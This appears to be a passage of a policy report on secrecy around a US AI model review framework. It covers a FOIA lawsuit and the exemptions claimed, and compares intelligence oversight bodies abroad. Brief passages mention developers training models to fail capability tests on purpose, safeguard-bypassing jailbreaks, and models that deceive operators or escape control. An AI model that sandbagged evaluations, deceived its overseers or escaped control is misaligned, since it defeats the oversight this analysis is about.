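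Smaller companies object on commercial grounds. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. But their exemption also spares them the delay and cost of a review, so the net effect is uncertain. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies at the August meeting that they might include open models later.

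The secrecy may also weaken the review. Companies that officials did not brief may decline to take part because they know too little about the terms, according to Semafor. Their absence matters little if their models are not advanced enough to qualify, and sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. But it would leave a serious gap in the review if an uninvited company suddenly caught up with the leaders.

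### Would publication do harm?

The White House has said little in its defense. It argues that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Mitchell reports that the White House also argues that the document will keep changing as the technology develops.

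The argument for keeping the test secret is strong. Testers may use unrepaired software flaws to find out whether a model can break into a computer, and publishing those flaws would help attackers. A developer who knew the test questions could also avoid designation by training a model to fail them while keeping its other hacking skills. The choice of questions might also reveal what the NSA knows how to do.

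Mitchell reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation of technology, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". He is mostly right. Officials could remove the detailed rules for storing a model, which might help a thief, and the list of trusted partners, which would show spies which organizations have early access. A description of who conducts the review and how they choose partners would not help anyone cheat on the test. A changing document does not have to be secret either, since agencies routinely publish rules and then amend them.

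The Congressional Research Service likens the order's treatment of AI to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Members publish lists of controlled goods, often with exact technical thresholds. The US list, for example, specifies how powerful a computer chip can be before its maker needs a license to sell it to certain countries. The government can still keep the intelligence behind a threshold secret, and the law generally keeps license applications confidential.

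Publishing a threshold does make it easier to evade. In October 2022 the Commerce Department set limits on the AI chips that companies could sell to China. Nvidia soon designed a chip that stayed below one of the limits and legally sold it in China. A year later the department rewrote the rule. The episode supports the government's worry that companies will game published thresholds, but it also shows that outsiders could see the loophole and press officials to close it. If the NSA sets its secret threshold too high, a dangerous model could escape review without Congress knowing that the threshold was the problem.

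A threshold for hacking ability is harder to publish than one for chips, because engineers can calculate a chip's performance from its design. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump has revoked, used a similar calculation for AI models, requiring companies to report on any model trained with more than a published amount of computing. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that the new benchmark could mark a move away from such measures. Testing what a model can do is probably a better guide to danger than measuring the computing used to train it. Officials could still describe the threshold in words, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help, and keep the test questions secret.

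The framework also lets developers ask whether a model they are building is covered, and they can learn something about the threshold from each answer. A large company that submits several models a year could eventually estimate the threshold well, while legislators and smaller companies would still have to guess.

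## What freedom of information and declassification can reach

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue if the agency refuses. Requesters don't have to show that a secret program harmed them, a requirement that most lawsuits over surveillance failed to meet. In 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy used FOIA to request the White House's framework for reviewing AI models, and the government withheld every record it found.

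### The request and the lawsuit

Protect Democracy sent the same records request to four agencies on August 7, four days after a White House official said the framework was complete. The agencies were the Treasury, the White House science office, the Commerce Department bureau that had put export controls on Anthropic's models, and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy from within the White House. The group asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, the legal authority for the review, and similar records on GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse through which agencies and companies share information about software flaws. Protect Democracy stresses in its *Complaint* (2026) that it did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

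FOIA gives an agency 20 working days to answer a request and ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite an urgent one. Only ONCD met the ten-day deadline, replying on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau didn't respond in time, and the science office said the request had to be submitted another way.

ONCD did have a backlog of requests, which the *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) puts at 239 for the second quarter of the fiscal year. The law professor David Pozen, quoted in Foster (2026), calls FOIA offices "chronically underfunded and historically low-status". But in the third quarter ONCD processed 110 requests, received only 13 and cut its backlog to 144. The main document it had to find was also only seven pages long and a week old.

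Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the court to order a response by the end of the month. It argued that the records would soon be useless, because new models were already going through the review and California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal rules. Courts have sometimes ordered agencies to respond faster for such reasons. As Protect Democracy noted, a judge did so in 2006 for records on the legal justification for President Bush's warrantless wiretapping, while Congress was holding hearings on it. But an agency can respond quickly and still withhold the records. The Justice Department did not release a mostly readable version of its main 2004 opinion on that program until 2014.

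The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint filing on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its demand to four items: the framework's text, the terms companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, and records identifying the legal authority for both programs.

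### Thirty records, none released

ONCD replied for all four agencies on October 30, exactly twelve weeks after the original request. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, but it withheld all of them in full and said it could not separate out any part for release.

The reply came with a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 court case, in which an agency lists each record it withheld and the exemption it claims. Without one, a requester would have to argue about documents that only the agency has seen. Protect Democracy posted this index online, and Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site, gives the most detailed public account of it.

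| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (other secrecy laws), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

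Even an index of withheld records can be informative. This one shows officials were approving trusted partners at least five weeks before they finished the framework. The only record the government cited for its legal authority was a draft of Trump's order, written nine days before he signed the final version. The draft includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose secret opinions had supported warrantless surveillance. That office may hold a fuller analysis, but the Justice Department was not among the agencies Protect Democracy sued. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, so either the agencies gave companies no written terms or the search missed them.

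As of December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether the government may withhold these records.

### How an unclassified document became a national security secret

FOIA's Exemption 1 protects information only if officials have properly classified it under an executive order, so a document that is merely sensitive does not qualify. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that hears many FOIA cases, applied this test using Executive Order 13526, which sets the criteria for classification.

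In August, officials had described the framework as unclassified. The published accounts of the October letter don't explain what changed.

The August statement may have been wrong, or true of most of the text but not of a paragraph that reveals something about the threshold. Officials may also have classified the document after Protect Democracy asked for it. Executive Order 13526 allows this for information the government has never officially released, but only one document at a time and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official. A judge could ask who ordered the classification, when and why. If officials did not follow this procedure, Exemption 1 does not apply.

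The government's letter, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, predicts "grave damage to national security". That matches neither the "serious damage" required for a Secret marking nor the "exceptionally grave damage" required for Top Secret. The wording may be loose drafting, but a court could reasonably ask how officials had marked the document.

Officials' conduct is also hard to reconcile with the classification claim. They went over the framework with invited companies on August 4, and the index describes most of the partner notices as emails. Either everyone who received this material had a clearance and a secure channel, or officials did not treat it as classified at the time.

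Sharing the text with companies does not by itself defeat the exemption. Courts normally require an official public disclosure that matches the information requested, and an unnamed official's remark to a reporter would probably not count. The remark is still evidence about whether the document was classified in August.

### The other exemptions

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps secret. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a reason to withhold the records. That act protects threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. It clearly covers a company's report of a software flaw, but it is hard to see how it covers rules that the government wrote and gave to companies. Protect Democracy had wanted the records partly to inform the debate over whether Congress should extend the act, which was due to expire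 on September 30.

An agency must normally release whatever it can reasonably separate from exempt material. The usual rule, as stated by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, is that an agency may withhold both only if they are "inextricably intertwined." According to Axios, the framework was supposed to cover subjects such as confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It is hard to believe that every sentence on those subjects would endanger the country. But FOIA Advisor describes a 2026 export-control ruling in which a judge held that agencies need not separate out the releasable parts of records withheld under Exemption 3. If other judges agree, an agency could withhold a whole document because one paragraph is protected.

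Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation, legal advice and communications with the President. The draft executive order is a typical example of what it covers. The framework is not, because it was a finished policy, and the protection for deliberation generally ends when an agency adopts a policy. The government had also shown the framework to outsiders. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 did not cover papers that Indian tribes had sent to the Interior Department while pursuing their own interests, and the AI companies that commented on the framework also had their own interests.

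The government may have a stronger claim under the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. The privilege belongs to the President, but it can protect papers his advisers prepared even if an agency holds a copy. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, overlooked this when he argued that these agencies "do not have executive privilege", as Mitchell reported. But the privilege has limits. In 2013, Judge Ellen Huvelle warned against governing by "secret law" and ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely so that agencies could carry it out. The AI framework is more like that directive than like private advice to the President.

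The government's most convincing claim is that Exemption 4 covers the messages about trusted partners. The government says these messages derive from confidential customer lists, which companies normally keep private. However, this exemption would not justify withholding the rules for choosing partners.

### How far judges look

In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges in FOIA cases could not question a record's classification. The next year Congress overrode President Ford's veto and changed the law to let judges read classified records privately and decide whether officials had classified them properly. Judges therefore have clearer authority to examine secrets under FOIA than when the government invokes the state secrets privilege.

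Judges seldom use this power fully. Another ruling by the D.C. Circuit (2025) restates the usual test. A judge can accept an agency's sworn statement if it is reasonably specific, the information logically falls within the exemption, and there is no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith. In national security cases, judges also give substantial weight to an agency's prediction of harm. Most requesters have no contrary evidence because they have not seen the records. But Protect Democracy has the August remarks, which give a judge good reason to read the seven-page framework rather than rely on a description of it.

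Courts sometimes reject agencies' arguments for withholding records. Judge Beryl Howell rejected the CIA's claim that a statute protecting details of its organization and personnel covered almost anything its staff used in their work, a ruling the Federation of American Scientists called a "rare judicial setback" for the agency. Overlapping exemptions make it harder for such rulings to lead to disclosure. In a September 2025 case summarized by the Justice Department (2025), intelligence officials had withheld parts of a letter from Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich under both Exemption 1 and Exemption 3. The judge found that both claims depended on whether release would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods, so an agency that persuades a judge on that point wins on both claims.

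### When the government will not admit that records exist

An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked about the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the news, the CIA refused to say whether it had any relevant records. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit accepted that an agency could answer this way, but required it to justify the refusal in as much public detail as possible.

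An agency that gives a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that records exist, provides no index, so the requester learns nothing about the number, dates or subjects of any records. The government could not plausibly respond this way about the AI framework, since Trump had ordered it publicly. It probably would for a model whose existence was secret, and a requester who doesn't suspect that such a model exists will not ask about it. Official statements can defeat a Glomar response, but a leak usually cannot. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because the President and his advisers had discussed the strikes in public.

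FOIA does not cover some offices, even if none of their work is classified. It excludes the President's closest staff, and courts have also excluded the National Security Council. The Office of the National Cyber Director does not process requests for the White House Office, according to its *FOIA and Legal* page. Congress is also exempt, which is one reason the full Senate study of CIA interrogation remains secret. Congress has also let the CIA, the NSA and some other agencies exclude certain operational files from their searches. FOIA generally does not cover a contractor's own records unless an agency obtains them. If a president ran an AI project from the National Security Council through private companies, requesters could obtain few of its records.

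### Asking for declassification

Someone who wants a particular classified document can instead request a mandatory declassification review. The agency must then review whether the document still needs protection, but it is not required to release it. The requester must describe the document precisely, and information involved in a pending lawsuit is not eligible, so the framework cannot be requested this way while Protect Democracy's case continues.

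A requester who loses within the agency, or waits more than a year for a first answer, can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members represent the departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the President's national security adviser. In its first two decades, the panel released additional information from roughly three quarters of the documents it decided on. Officials from other agencies, then, often disagree with the one that wanted to keep the secret. The figure can't be applied to all secrets, because people tend to appeal when they have a good case and many of the documents were old. The panel is also slow, with more than a thousand appeals waiting by the early 2020s.

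Documents that nobody requests still reach the 25-year limit. If officials classified the framework in 2026, it would be due for automatic declassification at the end of 2051. They could have set an earlier date, and the default is ten years when they cannot choose one. But agencies can keep some information secret for longer, including details of codebreaking and the most advanced technology in US weapons. Officials could try to apply those exceptions to an AI model built for hacking or for use in a weapon.

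Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board in 2000 to advise on what the government should release. Members of Congress can ask the board to examine particular records, but it can only recommend their release, and the executive branch decides whether to declassify them. When senators asked for its help in 2006 with reports on prewar intelligence about Iraq, the board said it could not begin without the White House's approval. Congress later clarified that the board did not need that approval to begin.

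### Disclosure at the speed of AI

Federal agencies had about 267,000 overdue FOIA requests at the end of fiscal 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the most capable model on its index kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, a new model could have taken the lead between Protect Democracy's request and the October refusal. A year-long declassification review would last as long as about seven such leads, not counting any appeal.

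Delays in disclosure matter most for decisions about a particular model. If officials missed a dangerous ability in testing, outsiders would need to see the results before release, or soon enough afterward to limit the harm. The names of the trusted partners are also much less useful once everyone has the model. Protect Democracy claims that information about the framework itself could become stale within weeks. This is less convincing, because the framework's rules on who reviews a model and who chooses the partners may apply to many successive models.

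Fast progress in AI also weakens the case for long secrecy. A test that separates dangerous models from safe ones in 2026 may be useless to a rival in 2029, when ordinary models can pass it. Some facts would stay sensitive for longer, such as a training method nobody else had discovered or a flaw that remained in newer systems, but a standard 25-year term applies equally to both kinds of information.

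### Does eventual disclosure deter wrongdoing?

Slow disclosure may still have value, because officials who expect historians, inspectors or courts to read their memos may behave better, even if the public learns nothing at the time. This is plausible for lawyers and career officials who care about their reputations, but the consequences of exposure are often mild. After the Justice Department's secret opinions on interrogation became public, the department's ethics investigators found that John Yoo, who helped write them, had committed misconduct. In 2010 a senior official reduced that finding to poor judgment, and Yoo kept his professorship.

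Fear of disclosure can lead officials to destroy evidence, as the CIA's destruction of its interrogation tapes suggests. They can also avoid creating evidence by making decisions in conversation. Declassification after 25 years is a weaker deterrent for officials who will be retired or dead by then, and a later judgment could not undo the harm if a model had already escaped control or helped someone seize power.

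Any such deterrent depends on the records surviving, which is no longer certain in the White House. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes a president's official records public property and eventually opens most of them. *Watchdog, Historians Sue to Block Trump's Effort to Evade Records Law* (North Dallas Gazette, 2026) reports that the Office of Legal Counsel declared the act unconstitutional in early 2026 and concluded that Trump "need not further comply" with it. The article gives the account of two groups that sued to overturn the opinion. If the opinion stands, a president could destroy the records of a project run from his own office before historians saw them.

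Courts can order officials to preserve records once someone sues. On November 23, Judge Amy Berman Jackson did so in a case about Project Meridian, a closed Pentagon panel on future military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that the order covers emails, text messages, drafts and meeting notes. The Pentagon had promised to keep relevant records, but Jackson was concerned that its contractor, MITRE, had not disclosed its retention policies to the court.

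## How the United Kingdom and other democracies oversee secret agencies

In the United States, most of the people who oversee secret programs are legislators and judges with many other duties. Several other democracies rely more on specialist watchdogs with cleared staff and a legal right to see secrets. Britain has an unusually wide range of these watchdogs, and a government institute that tests frontier models and publishes some of its findings. Canada, the Netherlands, Germany and Norway have each tried an approach that differs from Britain's in a way that matters for AI.

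### The Intelligence and Security Committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee is Britain's nearest equivalent to the US intelligence committees. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it has nine members from the two Houses of Parliament, none of them ministers. Each House appoints its own members, but only from people the Prime Minister has nominated after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, so the Prime Minister can keep anyone off the committee. The committee elects its own chair.

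Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee may examine the spending, policy and operations of the domestic security service MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the eavesdropping agency GCHQ. It can look into a particular operation only if the Prime Minister asks it to, if the agencies volunteer the information, or if it and the Prime Minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest. If officials treated the continual retraining of an AI model as one long operation, the last condition might never be met.

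The agencies must give the committee what it asks for unless a minister vetoes the request. A minister can do so if the information is sensitive and national security requires withholding it even from the committee. A minister can also withhold anything they would properly refuse to show an ordinary parliamentary committee, for reasons not limited to national security.

The Intelligence and Security Committee sends every report to the Prime Minister before publication. After consulting the committee, the Prime Minister can require it to remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. The committee cannot overrule that decision, whereas the US Senate can vote to publish over a president's objection. The committee does have some protection against needless cuts, because an agency head who wants to keep a cut that it has rejected must appear in person to argue for it, according to its *Annual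 Report 2023–2025* (2025). Asterisks in the published text show readers where each cut was made.

### The detainee inquiry and the Russia report

In 2007 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of British complicity in "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of prisoners to places where they risked torture. It had to revise that view after the 2013 act gave it stronger powers to obtain documents. For its second inquiry, *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018), it reviewed 40,000 documents and heard 50 hours of evidence. It found three cases in which MI5 or MI6 had helped pay, or offered to help pay, for another country's rendition operation. It also counted 232 cases in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services when they knew of mistreatment or should have suspected it. Some of these may overlap with other cases in the report.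 The committee found no evidence that British officers had physically mistreated prisoners themselves.

The committee then asked to question officers who had been in the field. Prime Minister Theresa May allowed it to question only four witnesses, citing the others' junior rank or involvement in legal proceedings. She also barred those four from discussing specific cases. The committee decided that it could not produce a credible report on those terms and ended the inquiry. It published what it had and warned that its conclusions were provisional.

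Junior officers can fairly claim protection from politicians, but the committee could have heard them in private, as it hears most witnesses. Nothing could fully replace their testimony, because the committee found that formal records were missing for part of the period. The US Senate's investigators, by contrast, could use interviews the CIA had already recorded. In 2019 the British government declined to set up a judge-led inquiry to finish the work.

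A Prime Minister can also delay a report's publication. In 2019 the committee finished a report on Russian interference in British politics and sent it to Boris Johnson on October 17, after the agencies had agreed to the text. He did not clear it before Parliament dissolved for the December election. The Institute for Government, a think tank, writes that the delay seemed to be about the committee's conclusions rather than the need to protect secrets. One conclusion was that the government had not tried to find out whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Johnson cleared the report after he won the election, but the old committee had dissolved and could not publish it, and Parliament did not appoint a new one until July 2020.

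When the new committee met, its members rejected Johnson's preferred chair and elected another Conservative, Julian Lewis, with opposition votes. Johnson expelled Lewis from the parliamentary party for five months. The committee published the Russia report within a week of its first meeting, so the members' right to elect their own chair had some practical value. But Britain had gone more than eight months without the committee, which is the only one in Parliament that regularly sees secret intelligence. It went without the committee again for more than six months after Parliament dissolved in May 2024.

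### Who employs the committee's staff

The committee's staff work for the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, and since 2013 the committee has overseen two of that department's units. Ministers promised safeguards when they created this conflict of interest. In its annual report, the committee says officials have "completely ignored" those promises in recent years and put its staff under exceptional pressure.

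Between 2013 and the 2024–25 financial year, the Cabinet Office cut the committee's staff allocation from about 15 posts to nine and its budget from £1.84 million to £1.425 million. The two Cabinet Office units it oversees more than doubled in size over the same period. The committee says it sometimes could not perform its legal duties. It wants an independent office, which would probably require Parliament to amend the 2013 act.

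The committee's remit is also out of date. A memorandum agreed with the Prime Minister in 2013 lists the bodies it oversees outside the three main agencies. Since 2018, governments have moved security work into other departments, including those for business and education, without adding the new teams to the list. Ordinary parliamentary committees oversee those departments but have no routine way to handle secret material. A government could therefore avoid routine scrutiny of a classified AI project by putting it in one of these departments, without passing a law to exempt it.

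In April 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis said that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the extra money and staff the committee wanted and was reviewing the memorandum, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). No new memorandum is known to have followed by December.

In February 2026, a House of Commons vote gave the committee more power over publication in one case. The House ordered the government to release papers about Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, with the committee deciding which of them had to stay secret to protect national security or international relations. Officials confirmed in writing that the Prime Minister could not overrule it (Bennett, *PM cannot overrule committee on release of Mandelson papers, officials confirm*). In May the committee announced decisions on 337 documents. It also accused the government of withholding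 others without authority (Paul, *Redactions to Mandelson files 'too broad', says watchdog*). The process was still under way on November 5, when the Cabinet Office's top official, Catherine Little (2026), wrote that the police had cleared more papers for release and that some might need to go to the committee.

### Judges who approve warrants

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must normally approve a minister's warrant for the most intrusive surveillance methods before the surveillance begins. The commissioner reviews whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency the agency may start at once, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days. If a commissioner refuses, the minister can appeal only to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system and whose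 office also inspects the agencies afterward.

The commissioners depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2019 MI5 admitted that it had stored intercepted material on computer systems without proper controls on copying and deletion. The commissioners had approved warrants on the assurance that such controls existed, and people in MI5 had known of the problem for years. Adrian Fulford, the commissioner at the time, found the handling unlawful and made MI5 satisfy him about its safeguards before further warrants could go ahead. The power to refuse future warrants gave him leverage that the Senate investigators examining the CIA never had, but he could use it only after he learned of the problem.

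An AI project would need a commissioner's approval to collect some of its training data, but not to train or use a model. In 2024 Parliament created a lighter procedure for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted to train machine learning systems on them. A commissioner approves a category of such datasets, and the agency can then add individual datasets to it without the commissioner's approval.

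### The Investigatory Powers Tribunal

Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance by a British agency can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a panel of senior judges and lawyers created in 2000. The complainant does not have to prove that surveillance took place, which avoids the standing problem that ended *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*. The tribunal can order the agencies to search their records, and it can decide whether an alleged program would be lawful if it existed. If a complaint fails, the tribunal says only that it has made no finding in the complainant's favor, so the person never learns whether there was lawful surveillance or none at all.

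The Investigatory Powers Tribunal first ruled against an intelligence agency in February 2015, nearly fifteen years after it was created. In a case that civil liberties groups brought after Edward Snowden's leaks, it found that GCHQ's use of communications intercepted by the NSA had been unlawful until late 2014, because the government had kept the rules secret until it disclosed a summary during the case. European human rights law requires the public to have some idea of the rules for surveillance. A few months later the tribunal found that GCHQ had also kept Amnesty International's messages for longer than its rules allowed. Amnesty's American branch had lost its challenge to US surveillance law, *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, two years earlier.

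In October 2016 the tribunal ruled on two programs that had stayed secret for much longer. The agencies had collected records of phone and internet use in bulk since 1998 and had built large datasets about people, most of whom were of no intelligence interest. The tribunal held that both programs had violated the right to privacy until the government acknowledged them in 2015. The public first learned of the datasets in March 2015, from a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee.

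Under these rulings, a program can be illegal because its rules are secret, even if officials follow them. A British court could apply the same principle to an AI system that used personal data under unpublished rules. But in both cases the agencies could largely fix the legal problem by publishing an outline of what they were already doing, and the collection continued.

### Closed hearings and agent X

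American judges may dismiss a civil lawsuit when the evidence is too secret for the other side to see. The Justice and Security Act 2013 gave British judges an alternative called a closed material procedure. The government shows its secret evidence to the judge and to a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who argues for the excluded party. After seeing the evidence, the special advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that party without the court's permission. The advocate can still point out gaps in the government's logic, but usually cannot check its factual claims with the party, such as whether he was in a particular city on a given date.

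Supporters of the procedure argue that it lets judges decide cases that would otherwise collapse. Critics, including many special advocates, object that a person can lose without learning why. In cases about liberty, such as those involving strict controls on terrorism suspects, judges have required the government to disclose the gist of the allegations, but this duty does not extend to every civil claim.

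The case of an MI5 informant known as agent X showed that British overseers could all receive the same false account. In 2022 the government went to court to stop the BBC from naming him in a report about his violence toward a partner. MI5 testified that it had never confirmed or denied to the BBC that he was an agent, although one of its officers had told a BBC reporter that he was. In July 2025 the High Court concluded that MI5 had misled the court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the special advocates, according to Parallel Parliament's *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025). The commissioner's office had rewritten a report that originally contradicted MI5's evidence, according to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*.

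The truth emerged because the BBC reporter had taken part in the conversation. Secret evidence about an AI model would rarely have such an outside witness. The High Court also found serious flaws in the investigations that followed the discovery of the false evidence, so the commissioner's office ran a new one. Its July 2026 report found "serious and systemic failures" at MI5, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). MI5 apologized, and the home secretary promised closer oversight, as ABC News reported in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026).

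A new UK bill would give intelligence officers a legal duty to be candid with investigators. In January 2026 the government proposed an amendment that would make this duty depend on approval by the head of the officer's agency. Campaigners objected that agency heads could use this power to hide failures, and the government withdrew the amendment, according to Prospect's *Why the Hillsborough law campaigners are right to be resolute*.

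### Canada's right to information

Canada defines its watchdog's remit by subject, which avoids the problem of Britain's outdated list. Since 2019 the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has been able to review any national security or intelligence activity in any federal department. It has a legal right to all the information it considers necessary, including legal advice. The only exception is cabinet confidences, which cover ministers' private deliberations.

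One of its early reviews examined how the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to the NSA, gave other government offices the names of Canadians mentioned in its intelligence reports. The establishment had approved nearly all of the requests the reviewers examined, but they found that more than a quarter lacked enough justification. The establishment accepted their recommendations, which were not binding. But the reviewers complained for years that it would not let them search its computer systems directly. Its own staff found and supplied the records, which made the reviewers' right to see everything much weaker.

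### The Dutch board that rules in advance

The Netherlands has a three-member board, known by its Dutch initials TIB, that rules on whether a minister's permission for hacking, interception or certain other methods is lawful. If the board says no, the operation cannot begin. Two of its founding members were former judges, and the third was a computer security expert.

Soon after the board began work in 2018, it rejected the agencies' first requests to intercept internet cables in bulk because they had not shown why they needed to collect so much. The agencies complained that advance permission was too rigid for pursuing foreign hackers who kept changing servers. Parliament responded with a temporary law, in force since July 2024. It moves some checks on operations against hostile states' hackers from the board to another watchdog, which can order an operation to stop while it is running.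 The board's technical member, Bert Hubert, resigned in 2022 because he thought the planned law weakened oversight too much.

A board overseeing a government AI project could approve the start of a training run, but nobody would yet know what the finished model could do. The board would need to examine the model again during and after training, and have the power to stop the work each time.

### Germany and secrets from allies

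German overseers long had trouble getting access to secrets that came from foreign partners. In 2015 a parliamentary inquiry learned that Germany's foreign intelligence service had been using search terms supplied by the NSA, some aimed at European targets. The inquiry demanded the list of terms. The government refused because the United States had not agreed to its release, and instead let a former judge it chose inspect the list. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the refusal.

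The same court was stricter in May 2020, in a case brought by foreign journalists and the group Reporters Without Borders. It held that the German constitution protects even foreigners abroad from German surveillance. It also required independent, court-like oversight with access to everything relevant, and said that agreements with foreign services must not block that oversight. Parliament responded by creating the Independent Control Council, which started work in 2022. Six former federal judges on the council must approve the foreign intelligence service's most important surveillance measures in advance. They decide in secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often they refuse.

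The German judgment matters for any AI project that relies on allies or private companies. If a contract let a company veto disclosure of its training methods, the government could refuse an overseer's request as it refused the parliamentary inquiry. A law could prevent this by treating the overseer as part of the government for the purposes of such agreements.

### Norway's power to inspect

Norway's parliament elects a seven-member committee to oversee the secret services, but sitting legislators cannot belong to it. Members can enter the services' premises, in some cases without notice, and search their archives. The committee does not have to wait for a complaint or a briefing, so it can find things nobody has thought to ask about. It cannot give the services orders, and parliament has restricted its access to the foreign intelligence service's most sensitive information, such as the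 identities of sources.

In December 2019 the committee reported that the domestic security service had unlawfully collected and stored large amounts of data on airline passengers, including Norwegians of no security interest. The service stopped the practice. The committee could not order it to stop, but it reports to a parliament that can question the responsible minister.

### The UK AI Security Institute

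Testing AI models is the job of the UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science department, rather than any of these watchdogs. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Companies voluntarily give it access to frontier models, often before release. Its researchers test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how easily users can defeat their safeguards.

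The institute publishes many of its findings, but in varying detail. In May 2024 it reported that all five models it had tested were highly vulnerable to simple methods of bypassing their safeguards, and it identified the models only by color. Later that year it named Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in reports it wrote with its American counterpart. It has also released its testing software, so outsiders can run similar tests. It withholds test material that could help someone build a weapon, methods of bypassing safeguards that developers have not yet blocked, and companies' confidential information. Most of this secrecy is easy to defend, but hiding a model's name is harder to justify because customers cannot tell which product has the flaw.

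Ministers said in 2024 that they would give the institute a legal foundation, but Parliament has passed no law that establishes it or protects its freedom to publish. A minister could order it to stop publishing, as US officials reportedly did with the American testing center. Its researchers are civil servants, so they could lose their jobs for ignoring the order and might commit a crime if they published secret findings. Britain's freedom of information law would not help much, because it exempts anything that GCHQ supplied or that relates to it, regardless of the public interest. The companies also have some influence, because they could withdraw access if they disliked a report.

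In its present form, the institute would therefore be a poor overseer of a British government AI project. It is part of the government that would run the project, and its department is not on the Intelligence and Security Committee's list. Parliament could change the institute's legal status with one act, but its skills would be much harder to replace.

### Which features could oversee an AI project

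The Canadian approach needs the least adjustment. A watchdog with authority over a subject rather than a list of offices would keep that authority if a government moved an AI project between departments or into a company. It would need to run its own searches of training records and logs. In the United States, however, a president might claim that the Constitution lets him decide who sees classified information despite any law Congress has passed, while a Canadian prime minister has no comparable claim against an act of parliament.

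The British tribunal's method could also work elsewhere. The Chicago shipping broker whom a secret model had wrongly flagged could complain to such a tribunal without proving that the model existed. US federal courts could not hear her case on those terms because the Constitution requires standing, but a body within the executive branch could. The United States created one in 2022, the Data Protection Review Court, for Europeans who complain about American surveillance. They do not have to show that anyone watched them. But the court's judges work within the Justice Department under an executive order, which a president can revoke.

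The Intelligence and Security Committee depends much more on parliamentary government. The Prime Minister can influence its membership, budget and publications, and normally leads the House of Commons majority that would have to object. The system works best when the government's own legislators rebel or fear embarrassment, as in the dispute over the Mandelson papers. A US president has no formal say in who sits on the congressional intelligence committees, and the opposing party sometimes controls them. Copying the British model would therefore weaken American oversight in this respect.

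Norway's inspections work partly because its services are small. Seven people could not inspect the NSA this way. An AI project might be easier to inspect, since its core team could number only a few hundred and inspectors could speak to most of the key staff. The amount of data would still overwhelm them. Norway's committee found the airline records by looking at what a service had stored, but inspectors could look at a model's weights for years without learning whether the model would deceive its operators. They would need experts like the AI Security Institute's researchers to test the model, and the right to run those tests without the project's consent.

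## How a president could use secrecy to capture an AI project

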